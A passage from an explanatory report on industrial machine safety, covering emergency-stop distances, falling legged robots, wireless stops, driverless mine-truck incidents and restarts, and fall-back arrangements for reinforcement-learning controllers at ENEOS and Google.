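S is the separation distance and K is the person's speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres a second for walking. T is the total stopping time, from the moment the sensor reacts until the machine is safe. D (D<sub>DS</sub> in the standard) allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it reacts. Z covers uncertainties such as measurement error or a brake that weakens with age.

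Suppose the safety electronics take 0.2 seconds to respond and the machine takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. A walking person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres in that time. If the allowances for D and Z add up to 0.4 metres, the light curtain must be at least 1.2 metres from the danger.

The result depends heavily on T. If worn brakes lengthened the stop to 0.7 seconds, the person would cover another 0.32 metres, which would use up most of the 0.4-metre allowance. Engineers who measure T therefore use the longest of ten measurements. The standard does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine. Someone running at 4 metres a second would cover 2 metres in half a second and reach the danger before the machine stopped.

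The 2024 edition adds a calculation for machines that move towards the person. Suppose a vehicle approaches at 1 metre a second and brakes evenly. It travels 0.2 metres while the electronics respond and 0.15 metres while it slows down, so the separation distance grows by 0.35 metres, to 1.55 metres.

The formula has no term for human reaction time, because the sensor acts without waiting for anyone to make a decision. A button adds that delay. Suppose a person takes 1 second to react and 1 second to reach for a nearby button. The vehicle then travels much further:

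| What triggers the stop | Delay before the stop begins | Distance the vehicle travels |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor on the vehicle | None | 0.35 m |
| A button within reach | 2 seconds | 2.35 m |
| A button 4 metres' walk away | 4.5 seconds | 4.85 m |

One second is also a short reaction time. Someone already watching the vehicle might react that quickly, but the takeover experiments suggest that a person busy with other work could need much longer. The button is still useful for dangers that develop slowly or that no sensor can detect, and for limiting harm after an accident has begun.

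### Robots that fall when the power goes

Cutting power to a legged robot can itself be dangerous because the robot may fall. If a rigid pole of height L tips over from upright, its top hits the floor at a speed of √(3*g*L), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 1.7 metres, that is about 7 metres a second, or 25 km/h. A real robot's joints may fold as it falls, changing the speed and direction of the impact. Anyone within about 1.7 metres of a robot that tall could be in its path.

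One alternative is to lower the robot before cutting the power. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes two kinds of software stop for Spot, the company's four-legged robot. One cuts power to the motors immediately. The other tells the robot to stop and sit down before cutting the power. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* recommends the second where possible, because Spot drops to the ground if it loses power suddenly.

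Like a category 1 stop, having a legged robot sit down before its power is cut relies on parts of the machine still working. This weakness is more serious in the robot because a saw's motor only has to brake, whereas sitting down requires working joints, sensors and balancing software. If the balancing software has failed, the stop depends on the component it is supposed to override. A sensible design would therefore try to lower the robot, cut the power after a fixed time whether or not it has sat down, and keep people out of the area where it could fall.

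Rainbow Robotics, a South Korean company, offers two emergency stops for its four-legged robot, the RBQ. According to the company's *Emergency Stop Procedures*, a button on the robot makes all the joints resist movement, so the robot may sink to the floor. The emergency button in the app cuts power to every motor. On flat ground, users should allow up to about 1 metre for the robot to stop. On a slope, it may slide or roll even after the power is off, because its legs do not lock.

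A person should be able to press an emergency stop without thinking, but that rule is hard to follow when pressing the button makes the robot lose its balance control. The company tells users to press it immediately in an emergency, but also warns that unnecessary use can add risk. Someone standing below the robot on a staircase would have good reason to hesitate. The button is also on the robot's rear, so a person in front of an approaching robot would have to reach past it. A remote stop removes the need to reach, but the person has to be carrying it.

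A protective stop can take effect before anyone needs to press the emergency stop. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the latest humanoid from Agility Robotics drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, so kneeling may be a better safe state than standing still. Dropping to its knees still takes time and space, and the separation distance has to allow for both.

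### Loads and chemical reactions

A robot arm bolted to the floor cannot fall over, but it can drop what it is holding. Suppose an arm is swinging a metal part at 2 metres a second, 1.5 metres above the floor, when its electromagnetic gripper loses power. The arm stops, but the part keeps moving, falls for about 0.55 seconds and lands 1.1 metres away.

The solution is to cut power to the motion but not to the grip. ISO 13850 mentions brakes and magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece in place, as equipment that may have to keep working after a stop. A gripper held closed by springs is safer still, since it keeps its grip in a power cut. Many robot arms similarly have spring-loaded brakes that engage when the power fails.

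Chemical reactors pose the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a vessel holds 10 tonnes of liquid in which a reaction releases 200 kilowatts of heat, and the cooling system removes heat at the same rate. Heating each kilogram by 1°C takes 2,000 joules. If an emergency stop switched off the cooling along with everything else, the liquid would start to warm at 0.6°C a minute.

The warming can accelerate, because many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10°C rise. If *r* is the initial rate of warming in °C per minute, the temperature would run out of control after about 10 ÷ (*r* × ln 2) minutes, which is 24 minutes here. This calculation assumes that the chemicals do not run out and that no heat escapes. In 2007, a reaction at T2 Laboratories in Florida ran away after its cooling failed, and the explosion killed four people.

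An emergency stop for such a reactor should shut off the supply of chemicals but keep the cooling, and usually the stirrer, running. The chemicals already in the vessel will keep reacting, so the operator may also need a way to add a substance that slows the reaction. The stop button therefore starts a shutdown sequence, and the equipment that carries it out needs its own reliable power supply.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that if a robot's permission to act can be withdrawn partway through a task, engineers should define approved exit states for it. For a swinging arm, this might mean putting down the part it is holding before it stops. The article recommends withdrawing permission at random moments to test whether the robot behaves as planned, and recording how quickly the withdrawal reaches the machinery.

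Testing an emergency stop at random moments can miss brief dangers. If an arm repeats a 60-second cycle in which a sudden stop is dangerous for only 2 seconds, each test has a 1 in 30 chance of catching the problem. Engineers would need 89 tests for a 95% chance of finding it. They should also test the moments they already suspect are dangerous, such as when the load is highest or moving fastest.

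Gill-Lakhowal points out that withdrawing a robot's permission to continue is different from an emergency, because nothing may have gone wrong. The robot can take several seconds to put down its load, but it doesn't have that time if its arm is about to crush someone. A machine may therefore need an ordinary stop that gives it time to reach a safe state, as well as an emergency stop that acts at once.

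### New rules for robots

ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the third edition of ISO 10218-1, has separate requirements for industrial robots' emergency, protective and normal stops, for power failures, and for moving a robot without drive power, which could help free a person like Urada. It also covers limits on stopping time and distance. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025), the revision took nearly eight years and was the first major one since 2011.

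The new edition sorts robots into two classes that affect how dependable their safety functions must be, and adds cybersecurity requirements. It also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because even an arm that pushes gently is dangerous if it is holding a knife, and only a complete application can be suitable for work alongside people.

The revision does not solve the problem of robots that fall. The companion standard on installing robots, ISO (2025), does not cover the movement of robots on mobile platforms or the handling of dangerous loads such as molten metal. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that must balance actively. Such robots were already working in industrial facilities when ISO received a proposal for a standard to fill the gap.

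The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. ISO listed it as a working draft in June 2025, and by mid-2026 it had become a committee draft, which national experts review before the wider vote on a draft international standard. A project to adopt it in Europe began in January 2026, according to DIN, Germany's standards body. ISO's *Robotics* describes the standard's scope as industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include robots with two or four legs and robots that balance on wheels.

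Even after publication, the standard will not cover underground work, places open to the public or potentially explosive atmospheres. The last exclusion means it would not apply to a legged robot inspecting parts of a refinery where flammable vapour may collect. A separate second part is to cover how companies integrate the robots into a workplace. Until then, manufacturers and employers must use their own risk assessments to decide how a balancing robot should stop and how far away people should stay.

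### Stops without a wire

Mobile machines often need a stop that people can carry, but a radio link can lose its signal. The machine cannot detect whether the battery has run out, a wall is in the way or someone has walked out of range, so the safe response is to stop. The portable device therefore keeps sending a signal that permits the machine to run, and the machine stops if the signal does not arrive.

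*Cableless control of machinery* (Bastiaans, van Leeuwen and Nagtegaal, 2024), a guide from the Dutch technology industry's association, collects the rules for wireless controls. Engineers use a risk assessment to set how long the signal may be lost before the machine stops, which should be no more than half a second. The machine has to show whether the link is working and warn the operator if the signal is weakening. The link's return must not restart the machine or cancel an earlier emergency stop.

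A short time limit makes the machine safer but causes more needless stops. Suppose a portable device sends ten messages a second and the radio loses 5% of them at random. A machine that stops after five missing messages in a row (half a second of silence) would stop needlessly about once every four days. With a limit of three messages, it would stop about every 14 minutes. Operators interrupted that often would soon look for ways to bypass the system. Real losses tend to come in bursts, for example when a vehicle passes behind a steel structure, so needless stops could be more frequent in both cases.

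The delay also adds to the stopping distance. Cattron's *Cutting the Cord on Safety*, from a company that sells wireless stops, gives a typical response time of 320 milliseconds for a device that workers clip to a belt. A vehicle moving at 1 metre a second would travel another 0.32 metres in that time. The delay is short compared with the time needed to walk 4 metres to a fixed button. The receiver connects in series with the existing wired stop circuit, so the wired buttons keep working.

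Bastiaans and colleagues require a fixed emergency stop on every machine with wireless control. One reason is that a portable control that is switched off or disconnected may look like a working one. In an emergency, someone could grab the inactive device, press its red button and lose several seconds before realizing nothing has happened. ISO warned about this confusion as early as 1996. Manufacturers can prevent it with a button that lights up only when it is active, a cover that hides an inactive button, or proper storage for unused devices.

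The Dutch guide allows phones and tablets to adjust settings or trigger a normal stop, but not an emergency stop unless the manufacturer adds suitable hardware and signal checks. If the person holding a wireless stop cannot see the whole area it controls, the machine also needs a fixed reset button nearby, so that someone has to check that the danger has passed. IEC (2025), a draft revision of the standard on wireless machine control, adds cybersecurity requirements because an attacker who imitated the "run" signal could keep a machine moving.

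For its software stop, Spot sends a number to a remote device, which has to return it with every binary digit flipped. Each reply brings a new number, so a program that has frozen or keeps repeating an old message cannot keep the motors on. The user sets how long the robot waits for a reply. For the connection that the robot's firmware checks, Boston Dynamics allows up to 65,530 seconds, more than 18 hours. Since version 3.3 of the software, users can also run the robot without the software stop. A company that relies on it therefore has to check both that it is active and that the time limit is short.

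A short time limit is also risky, because Spot turns off its motors when a reply doesn't arrive in time. On a level floor, this may damage only the robot, but on a staircase the robot could fall onto someone below. IEC 60204-1 allows for machines that need to reach a predetermined state before they stop. For a legged robot on stairs, this might mean continuing to the next landing without a radio link, which is safe only if the robot can detect people in its path by itself.

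## Driverless mine trucks: stopping when the radio link fails, and starting again

A driverless mine truck that loses its radio link can usually stop where it is, unlike a legged robot on a staircase, which might fall. The danger comes when the truck starts again, because someone may have walked up to it by then. Regulators in Queensland and Western Australia have described trucks that moved off by themselves while workers were nearby on foot.

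Driverless mine trucks carry rock and ore around open-cut mines. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study funded by the US government, put the world's fleet at 1,070 in 2022, with two-thirds of it in Australia. The number has grown quickly since then. One Chinese company, CiDi, has more than 1,700 driverless vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, according to *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do on public* (Nordqvist, 2026).

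### How the trucks find their way

The control room gives each truck a job, such as collecting a load from an excavator. The control system has a map of the mine's roads and reserves a stretch of road ahead of each truck that other driverless trucks cannot enter. The truck follows its route by satellite positioning, and lasers and radars at the front and rear detect obstacles.

Manned vehicles in the area normally carry equipment that reports their position to the system. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes a screen in the cab of a vehicle at a Rio Tinto mine. The screen shows nearby vehicles and "permission lines", which mark where each driverless truck is about to go. Every vehicle there has a red emergency button that can stop the system.

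At the mine studied in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), the trucks' sensors could not tell a tumbleweed from a vehicle. Mine staff told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that detection works poorly when trucks reverse and that trucks had hit obstacles behind them.

The trucks rely heavily on the network for information about the road ahead. If a truck loses its link, it makes a protective stop. It also stops if a manned vehicle gets too close to its path.

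### A turn that nobody had marked

A driverless truck can endanger people even when its radio link is working. Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a night-shift collision in *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. Haight and Burgess-Limerick say the collision happened at BHP's Jimblebar mine in August 2014.

The control room operator directed a truck to turn right and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The turn was on the system's map, but no sign or marking showed it on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way, and its driver presumably expected the truck to go straight on. The truck detected the cart in its path but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The cart driver had minor injuries.

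The cart had a display for monitoring the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. Another driver was zooming out on such a display to find a truck's path when the truck's headlights turned towards him, and a third was distracted by a display mounted between the front seats. A display is a weak safeguard if a driver has to look away from the road to use it. Before releasing the turn for use, the mine also needed to check that staff had marked it and told drivers about it.

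### Two trucks that moved as workers boarded

On 29 December 2019, a trailer providing wireless coverage failed at an open-cut mine in Western Australia. Two driverless trucks stopped, and the mine sent two workers to drive them away by hand. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) explains what happened next.

Both trucks still had a radio link. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost theirs, and the system was keeping a "safety bubble" clear around those vehicles. Staff believed that the trucks had lost their own link and could not resume by themselves. Staff began deactivating the disconnected vehicles in the system. When they deactivated the last one, the bubble disappeared and the trucks resumed their previous command.

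Each truck sounded its horn twice and drove forward. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way. The horn gave them a few seconds' notice, which was enough because both were alert and neither was yet in front of the wheels.

The trucks were in "exception" mode, in which the brakes are on but the truck can resume once the reason for stopping is gone. Workers should approach a truck only when it is in "suspended" mode. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the workers did not check them. Earlier communication faults may have made the workers less wary. The trucks did not detect the people about to board.

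The missing safeguard was a way for the workers to keep the trucks stopped themselves. WorkSafe WA told mines to define when a truck is safe to approach, make sure people in the field can tell, and consider moving stopped trucks by remote control. A lockable switch at the foot of the truck's ladder would be more dependable than a light, because it would keep the truck stopped whatever the control room did.

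### Reversing when the link returned

In February 2019, a truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in Western Australia stopped when it lost its Wi-Fi link. Press reports quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick say that when the link returned, the truck's laser sensors detected a parked truck behind it, and the truck stayed still. It then reversed into the parked truck. Fortescue's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick think there was clearly an error of some kind.

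The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023) describes a similar collision in August 2023 but doesn't name the mine. *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, identifies it as Goonyella, a coal mine part-owned by BHP. During a loss of communications, an excavator driver lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. The link came back as the driver was returning. A truck already in position for loading began reversing towards the excavator, and the driver could not move the excavator's arm out of the way in time. The truck damaged the arm, but the driver was unhurt.

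The truck was continuing the manoeuvre that the outage had interrupted, while the driver presumably believed the trucks would stay still until someone announced a restart. Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects, which suggests that the problem was how the mine had arranged the restart.

The inspectorate asks other mines whether an alarm sounds before trucks restart, whether staff must first make contact with everyone on the circuit, and what rules apply to leaving a machine during an outage. It also asks whether they have considered equipment that detects when an excavator's driver is out of the seat. Of these possible safeguards, the last would be the most dependable because it would not rely on anyone remembering to call.

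### Why the stop must outlast its cause

Suppose a truck may move whenever it has a radio link, a reserved road and no detected obstacle. If the link fails, the truck stops. When the link returns, all three conditions are met again and the truck moves, even if someone has started climbing its ladder in the meantime. The stop protects that person only if restarting also requires a deliberate check. For the same reason, an emergency stop latches, which means it stays engaged until someone resets it.

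The boarding incident shows that this problem extends beyond radio links. A bubble was keeping those trucks stopped, and staff cleared it without knowing this. Any automatic stop can end unexpectedly if the people relying on it don't know what caused it.

*The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an article from the US National Society of Professional Engineers, asks what authority governed the Goonyella truck's return to autonomous operation. It argues that the rules limiting a machine should run on the machine itself, so that they still apply when the network fails. This would only partly solve the problem, because the Goonyella truck moved after the network had come back. The rules would also have to prevent the machine from restarting without approval.

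Mines have a practical reason to prefer automatic restarts. If each truck's link worked 99.9% of the time, a level that NSPE says satellite providers commonly promise, it would be down for almost 9 hours a year. If each outage lasted 10 seconds, a truck would stop about nine times a day. For a fleet of 25 trucks with separate outages, a one-minute check of each restart would take more than three and a half hours a day in total.

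### Automatic, remote and on-site restarts

A large outage can stop the whole fleet at once. The table compares ways of restarting 25 trucks, assuming that a remote check takes one minute per truck and that a worker needs 15 minutes to reach, inspect and restart a truck on site. The comparison also allows 30 seconds to radio each driver of the ten manned machines assumed to be in the area.

| Method | Time until the last truck restarts | Main risk |
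|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Seconds | Nobody checks whether people are near the trucks |
| Remote, one truck at a time | 25 minutes | The operator may not see people on foot |
| Remote, all trucks after a radio check | 5 minutes | The check may miss someone without a radio |
| On site, by one worker | More than 6 hours | The worker has to approach every truck |

An on-site check gives the best view of the truck's surroundings but exposes the worker to the truck, as the boarding incident showed. Driving a stopped truck away manually can also be dangerous. In October 2018, a worker in Western Australia restarted a driverless truck on a ramp and drove it into the path of another. The restarted truck's positioning equipment was not yet broadcasting fully, so the other truck had no data showing it was there. Nothing in the cab warned the driver of the delay.

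For most outages, a remote restart after a radio check with drivers seems the best compromise. If a driver doesn't answer, the trucks near that driver should stay stopped. With this approach, staff would need to visit only trucks with a fault or an obstacle that the control room could not assess. It works only if the operator has time to call the drivers. Someone already looking after 25 trucks may not, especially since an outage also brings other calls, so a mine may need extra staff for restarts.

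Automatic restart might still be acceptable after an interruption of a second or two, which is too short for a driver to climb down from a cab. This time limit would not protect someone already on foot, so the mine would need another way to keep trucks away from that person.

### When braking cannot stop the truck

A stop command does little once a truck's tyres have lost their grip. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) lists five slides under "autonomous" for the week of 22 to 28 December 2025. All five trucks were empty and entered the oncoming lane. The summary gives distances of about 38, 63, 90 and 123 metres for four of them.

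A braking truck on level ground stops in a distance of *v*² ÷ (2*μg*), where *v* is its speed, *μ* is the friction between tyre and road, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 40 km/h, the stopping distance is about 13 metres on a firm road (*μ* = 0.5) and 63 metres on ice (*μ* = 0.1). On an icy downhill slope of 7 degrees, the truck would not stop, because gravity pulls it downhill harder than friction of 0.1 can hold it back.

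A truck in Western Australia lost traction at 47 km/h on a 7-degree ramp that staff had probably overwatered. It braked moderately and slowed to 9 km/h while staying in its lane. It then left its programmed path, which triggered hard braking, and slid into a bank at the side of the road. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suggest that emergency braking during a slide may not have been the best response, although the truck operated as designed.

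Losing the radio link can make a truck slide. At the mine that Pascoe and colleagues studied, trucks stopped immediately when they lost the network, which frequently took them out of their lanes. Gentler braking would reduce the risk of a slide but require more clear road ahead.

Slowing to 20 km/h beforehand works better, because it cuts the stopping distance on ice from 63 metres to 16. Human drivers could see rain, adjust their speed and warn one another, but the driverless trucks could not detect a wet road and relied partly on staff to set lower speed limits. The control room operator therefore has to learn about the road surface from people in the pit and intervene before a truck starts to slide.

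The British Columbia summary does not give the cause of the slides. It also lists two slides by loaded trucks under other headings. One ended in a collision, and first-aid staff then assessed an operator for back injuries. Without the hours that each kind of truck worked that week, the list cannot show whether driverless trucks slide more often.

### Have driverless trucks reduced injuries?

According to NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, accidents related to haul trucks caused 12 of the 55 deaths in US mining accidents in 2017 and 2018. Driverless trucks remove the danger to the driver, but people in other vehicles and on foot are still at risk.

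Pascoe and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, examining 998 truck incidents at one mine as it changed from manual to driverless trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify the mine as Jimblebar. Of the 566 incidents with manual trucks, 136 were injuries to drivers, and of the 432 with driverless trucks, three were injuries to technicians. If the hours driven are calculated from the paper's incident rates, these counts equal about 230 injuries per million hours with manual trucks and 6 with driverless ones.

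The difference is large enough to be good evidence that automation reduced injuries at this mine. But most of the benefit probably came from sparing drivers the jolts and long hours of sitting that hurt their backs, necks and shoulders, rather than from preventing collisions. The count of three injuries also excludes the water cart driver, who was hurt at the same mine during the study period, so the paper's categories may miss some injuries to people outside the trucks.

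The same paper reports a more widely quoted but less reliable result, that the mine's rate of truck incidents fell by 91% between the 2014 and 2018 financial years. Over the whole period, however, driverless trucks had 866 incidents per million hours and manual trucks had 968, a difference of only 11%. The paper gives a combined average of 921, but the highest rate in any single year was 858. An average cannot exceed every figure that goes into it, so at least some of these rates must be wrong or be based on different hours.

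By Rio Tinto's figures, its driverless sites had about 0.27 near-miss collisions involving trucks per million truck hours, compared with 2.76 at its manual sites. Most of the driverless sites were in Australia, so differences in roads, training or reporting could explain part of the tenfold gap. A near miss without a driver may have no witness to report it. Pascoe and colleagues found that staff had recorded many driverless incidents as "financial" rather than "safety", so a search for safety incidents would have missed them.

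Manufacturers make stronger claims. The trade publication Skillings reports that Komatsu has recorded no "system-induced" injuries since 2008, and that Caterpillar has had no reported injuries resulting from autonomous truck operations in more than 11 years. These figures depend on what a company counts as the cause of an injury. For example, the truck that hit the water cart was following its instructions, and the regulator blamed an unmarked intersection and poor management of road changes.

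Deaths are too rare for the available data to settle the matter. International Mining, another trade publication, quotes 8.9 million operating hours for Komatsu's driverless trucks at Rio Tinto sites. Even if nobody had died in that time, the true rate could be as high as one death per 3 million hours, since a fleet with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of no deaths over those hours. At that rate, a fleet of 500 trucks, each running 6,000 hours a year, would average one death a year.

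Truck hours are also an incomplete measure of exposure. To estimate the danger to people on the ground, researchers would need to know how many hours people spend near driverless trucks, how often they board them, and how often trucks restart after an outage. Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for incident reports internationally but found detailed ones only in Australia. Their Western Australian data cover 53 driverless truck incidents reported between 2010 and 2021 but don't include the hours needed to calculate a rate. They found no incidents with automated mining equipment among about 92,000 US records from 2010 to 2020, but that means little without knowing how much of this equipment was in use.

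### Escondida and the rules since 2025

A dispute at BHP's Escondida copper mine in Chile in August 2025 was partly about who counts as exposed. Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues, in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, report a workers' union's claim that a driverless truck had hit a mechanical shovel on 25 August and another had overturned the week before. BHP had announced in July that 33 driverless trucks were fully in operation in one part of the mine.

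BHP replied that one of the accidents had happened in March. It said that nobody had been exposed in the collision with the shovel, which it was still investigating, and that it had "totally eliminated" people's exposure when material is moved in the pit. The union's president answered that workers still maintain roads and do other jobs in the area. The union has often criticized BHP and has gone on strike during contract negotiations, so it has its own reasons to publicize accidents. Shovels and excavators generally still have a driver, as Australia's Mining Monthly pointed out after the Goonyella collision. BHP did not explain in its statement whether this shovel had nobody in it or whether the company considered its driver to be protected.

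Regulators have mostly let mines decide the details of restarting. Western Australia's code of practice on autonomous mining (WorkSafe WA, 2025) covers surface and underground mines, and inspectors may refer to it when ordering improvements. A senior inspector in the state has argued for judging how well each mine manages its risks instead of prescribing methods, so that the technology can keep developing. The state's newest guidance, WorkSafe WA's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (August 2026), includes the design and maintenance of haul roads, which affect how well trucks grip.

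After the Goonyella incident, the Mining and Energy Union called for Queensland's mine safety law to cover automated machinery and for clear guidelines on starting it. Its representative said that no vehicle should operate while a worker is on the ground in the area. That rule could stop production whenever anyone left a cab if it applied to a whole mine. A narrower rule would prohibit trucks from restarting near people until someone has accounted for them. Each mine could still choose between radio checks, seat sensors and lockable switches.

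## Learning controllers at ENEOS, Google and Borouge: limits, fall-back and handing control back

A driverless truck can wait in the pit until someone has checked that it is safe to move, but a distillation column runs day and night. If an operator switches off the column's controller, a person or another system has to start working the valves at once. This simpler, better-understood way of running the column is called a fall-back mode. It is especially important for a learning controller, because its behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation rather than from rules someone wrote, so operators may be unable to predict its next move.

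### Two valves that resisted automation

The ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay near a set level, or the quality of the butadiene falls. The column uses waste heat to save steam. Changes in the weather and the composition of the feed keep disturbing its operation.

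Plants usually automate such work in two ways. A PID controller adjusts a valve according to how far a reading is from its target, how long it has been off and how fast it is changing. Advanced process control uses a mathematical model of the process to set targets for PID controllers. The plant had tried and failed to automate two key valves by conventional means, according to *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story from Yokogawa, the Japanese company that supplied the learning controller. Operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

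ENEOS chose the column for this reason. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager there, said the company did not want to replace conventional controllers that already worked well. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), which Yokogawa sponsored, is based on his talk at a Yokogawa conference.

### Training in a simulator

The controller uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually learns to favour actions that score well. Experimenting on the real column would have been dangerous and expensive, so engineers used the plant's design information to build a simulated column, which the program could overfill without harming anyone.

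What the program learns depends on how engineers score it. Suppose they deduct one point for each per cent that the level strays from its target and one for each tonne of steam used per hour. Tight control strays by 1% and uses 10 tonnes, so it loses 11 points. Loose control strays by 4% and uses 8 tonnes, so it loses 12, and the program learns tight control. If the engineers deduct two points per tonne instead, tight control loses 21 points and loose control loses 20, so the program learns loose control.

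Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, warns that these programs can settle on a poor strategy without any sign that they have done so, and that their successes depend on accurate simulators. Because of these risks, the companies tested the trained controller on the plant's past records, including what it did when problems occurred, and then on live data. Yokogawa (2022) lists the satisfaction of veteran operators among the criteria. If engineers found the controller's behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear, they went back to training it.

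### From advice to control

For the next six months, the program only gave advice. Operators reviewed the valve settings it proposed and, if they accepted them, typed them into the distributed control system (DCS), the computer network from which they run the plant. If the advice came as often as the old adjustments, they had about 17,500 proposals to review.

*LC-Opt* (2025), a paper on liquid cooling in data centres, recommends a different intermediate stage called shadow mode. The controller uses live data to choose actions, but the software only logs them for comparison with those of the existing controller. This cannot harm the plant, but it doesn't show how the plant would respond to the new controller's actions. The ENEOS trial did show how a real column responded, but operators could reject bad advice, so it showed how well the controller worked with human screening. The accounts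 from ENEOS and Yokogawa don't include the number of proposals that operators rejected, which would have helped indicate how often the controller might go wrong by itself.

The controller then ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators never took over manually, and every product met its specification. ENEOS formally adopted the system after about a year of further testing, in which the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system used 40% less steam than manual control to hold the column's level. This figure does not cover steam use across the whole plant.

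By 2026, the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, a period that included maintenance shutdowns, without any problem that Sakura attributed to the model. It is less clear how well a single model works after changes to the plant. Yokogawa reported in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after modifications made during a shutdown, but its customer story describes a new version that started in April 2022, just after a shutdown.

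Four years is a long trial for a learning controller but short by the standards of plant safety. A controller that failed once every 16 months on average would still have about a 5% chance of running for four years without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that its controller fails no more than once in ten years, the rate assumed in the first section for normal control of the tank, ENEOS would need 30 years without a failure.

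### What happens when an operator stops the AI

Sakura said that at ENEOS "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rules limited what the controller could do, although the companies have not given the details in these accounts. Such a rule might keep a valve between 30% and 70% open, or stop it from moving more than 2% at a time. But a valve within its limits can still overfill a column if it stays in the wrong position for an hour. The plant therefore kept its existing alarms and interlocks, which respond to the column's condition whatever the controller is doing.

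Operators could also stop the AI and return to conventional control. During the 35-day run, several phoned a member of the plant's staff to ask whether they were allowed to. They were nervous because the AI was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, and they could not tell whether those moves were clever or faulty. Asking for permission takes time, as it did at Toledo. The AI normally keeps the level within 5% of its target, so the plant could let anyone switch it off without asking once the level leaves that band.

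Without the AI, operators presumably have to adjust these two valves by hand again, because conventional automation had never managed them. How well the column runs in this mode therefore depends on their skill. A plant employee later described this option as going "back to normal DCS operation", which sounds like switching to another automatic controller. The interlocks should still prevent an accident by shutting equipment down, but they don't keep the column running well.

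### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's cooling system has a fall-back that doesn't depend on manual skill. Data centres need constant cooling, and before AI, on-site computers ran the equipment by fixed rules. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a program that recommended better settings. DeepMind (2016) announced that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out and asked whether the system could carry them out itself.

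*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that followed. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. It then sent the best permitted action to the data centre. A person spending one minute checking each of the 288 daily decisions would have needed almost five hours a day.

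Several safeguards replaced that person. The AI discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The local control system checked the chosen action again before carrying it out. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the local rules would take over smoothly. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system switched automatically to a neutral state.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) explains how a similar algorithm measures confidence by training several neural networks on the same data from different random starting values. If their predictions of an action's effect differ, the system treats the prediction as uncertain. Suppose the water must stay below 12°C, and the networks predict an average of 11.4°C after an action, with a standard deviation of 0.4°C. If the engineers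 add two standard deviations for caution, the result is 12.2°C and the system rejects the action.

Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, which gave up some savings for safety. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months. These figures come from a comparison with past performance rather than a controlled trial, so other changes may have contributed.

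### What has become of Google's system

DeepMind and Google next tested a similar algorithm in two commercial facilities with Trane, which makes building control systems. The AI and Trane's rule-based controller took turns running the cooling, usually for a day each, over three months at each site. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand and found energy savings of about 9% and 13%. These figures are lower than the earlier ones but more convincing, especially because engineers had already tuned the rule-based controller.

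The daily alternation also kept showing that the fall-back controller still worked, whereas many plants might switch to theirs only in an emergency. The AI saved less in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment was close to full capacity and there was little left to optimise. A cautious building manager could therefore return to the rules on the hottest days, when a mistake would matter most, and lose little of the benefit.

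It is less clear how widely Google uses AI control in its own data centres today. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes the system in the present tense and says Google deployed it across the whole fleet from 2016. But in 2016 the system only gave advice, and in 2018 Gamble and Gao described direct control in "multiple" data centres, so the magazine's account is weak evidence of current use.

According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), a 2018 paper by Lazic and colleagues criticised the original claim of a 40% saving for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Lazic and colleagues documented a 17.9% cut in costs at Google's data centres with a controller that plans ahead using a model of the process. The review also cites savings of 14–21% from reinforcement learning in another working data centre. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization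 in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from real use has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms.

### A simple monitor and a trusted backup

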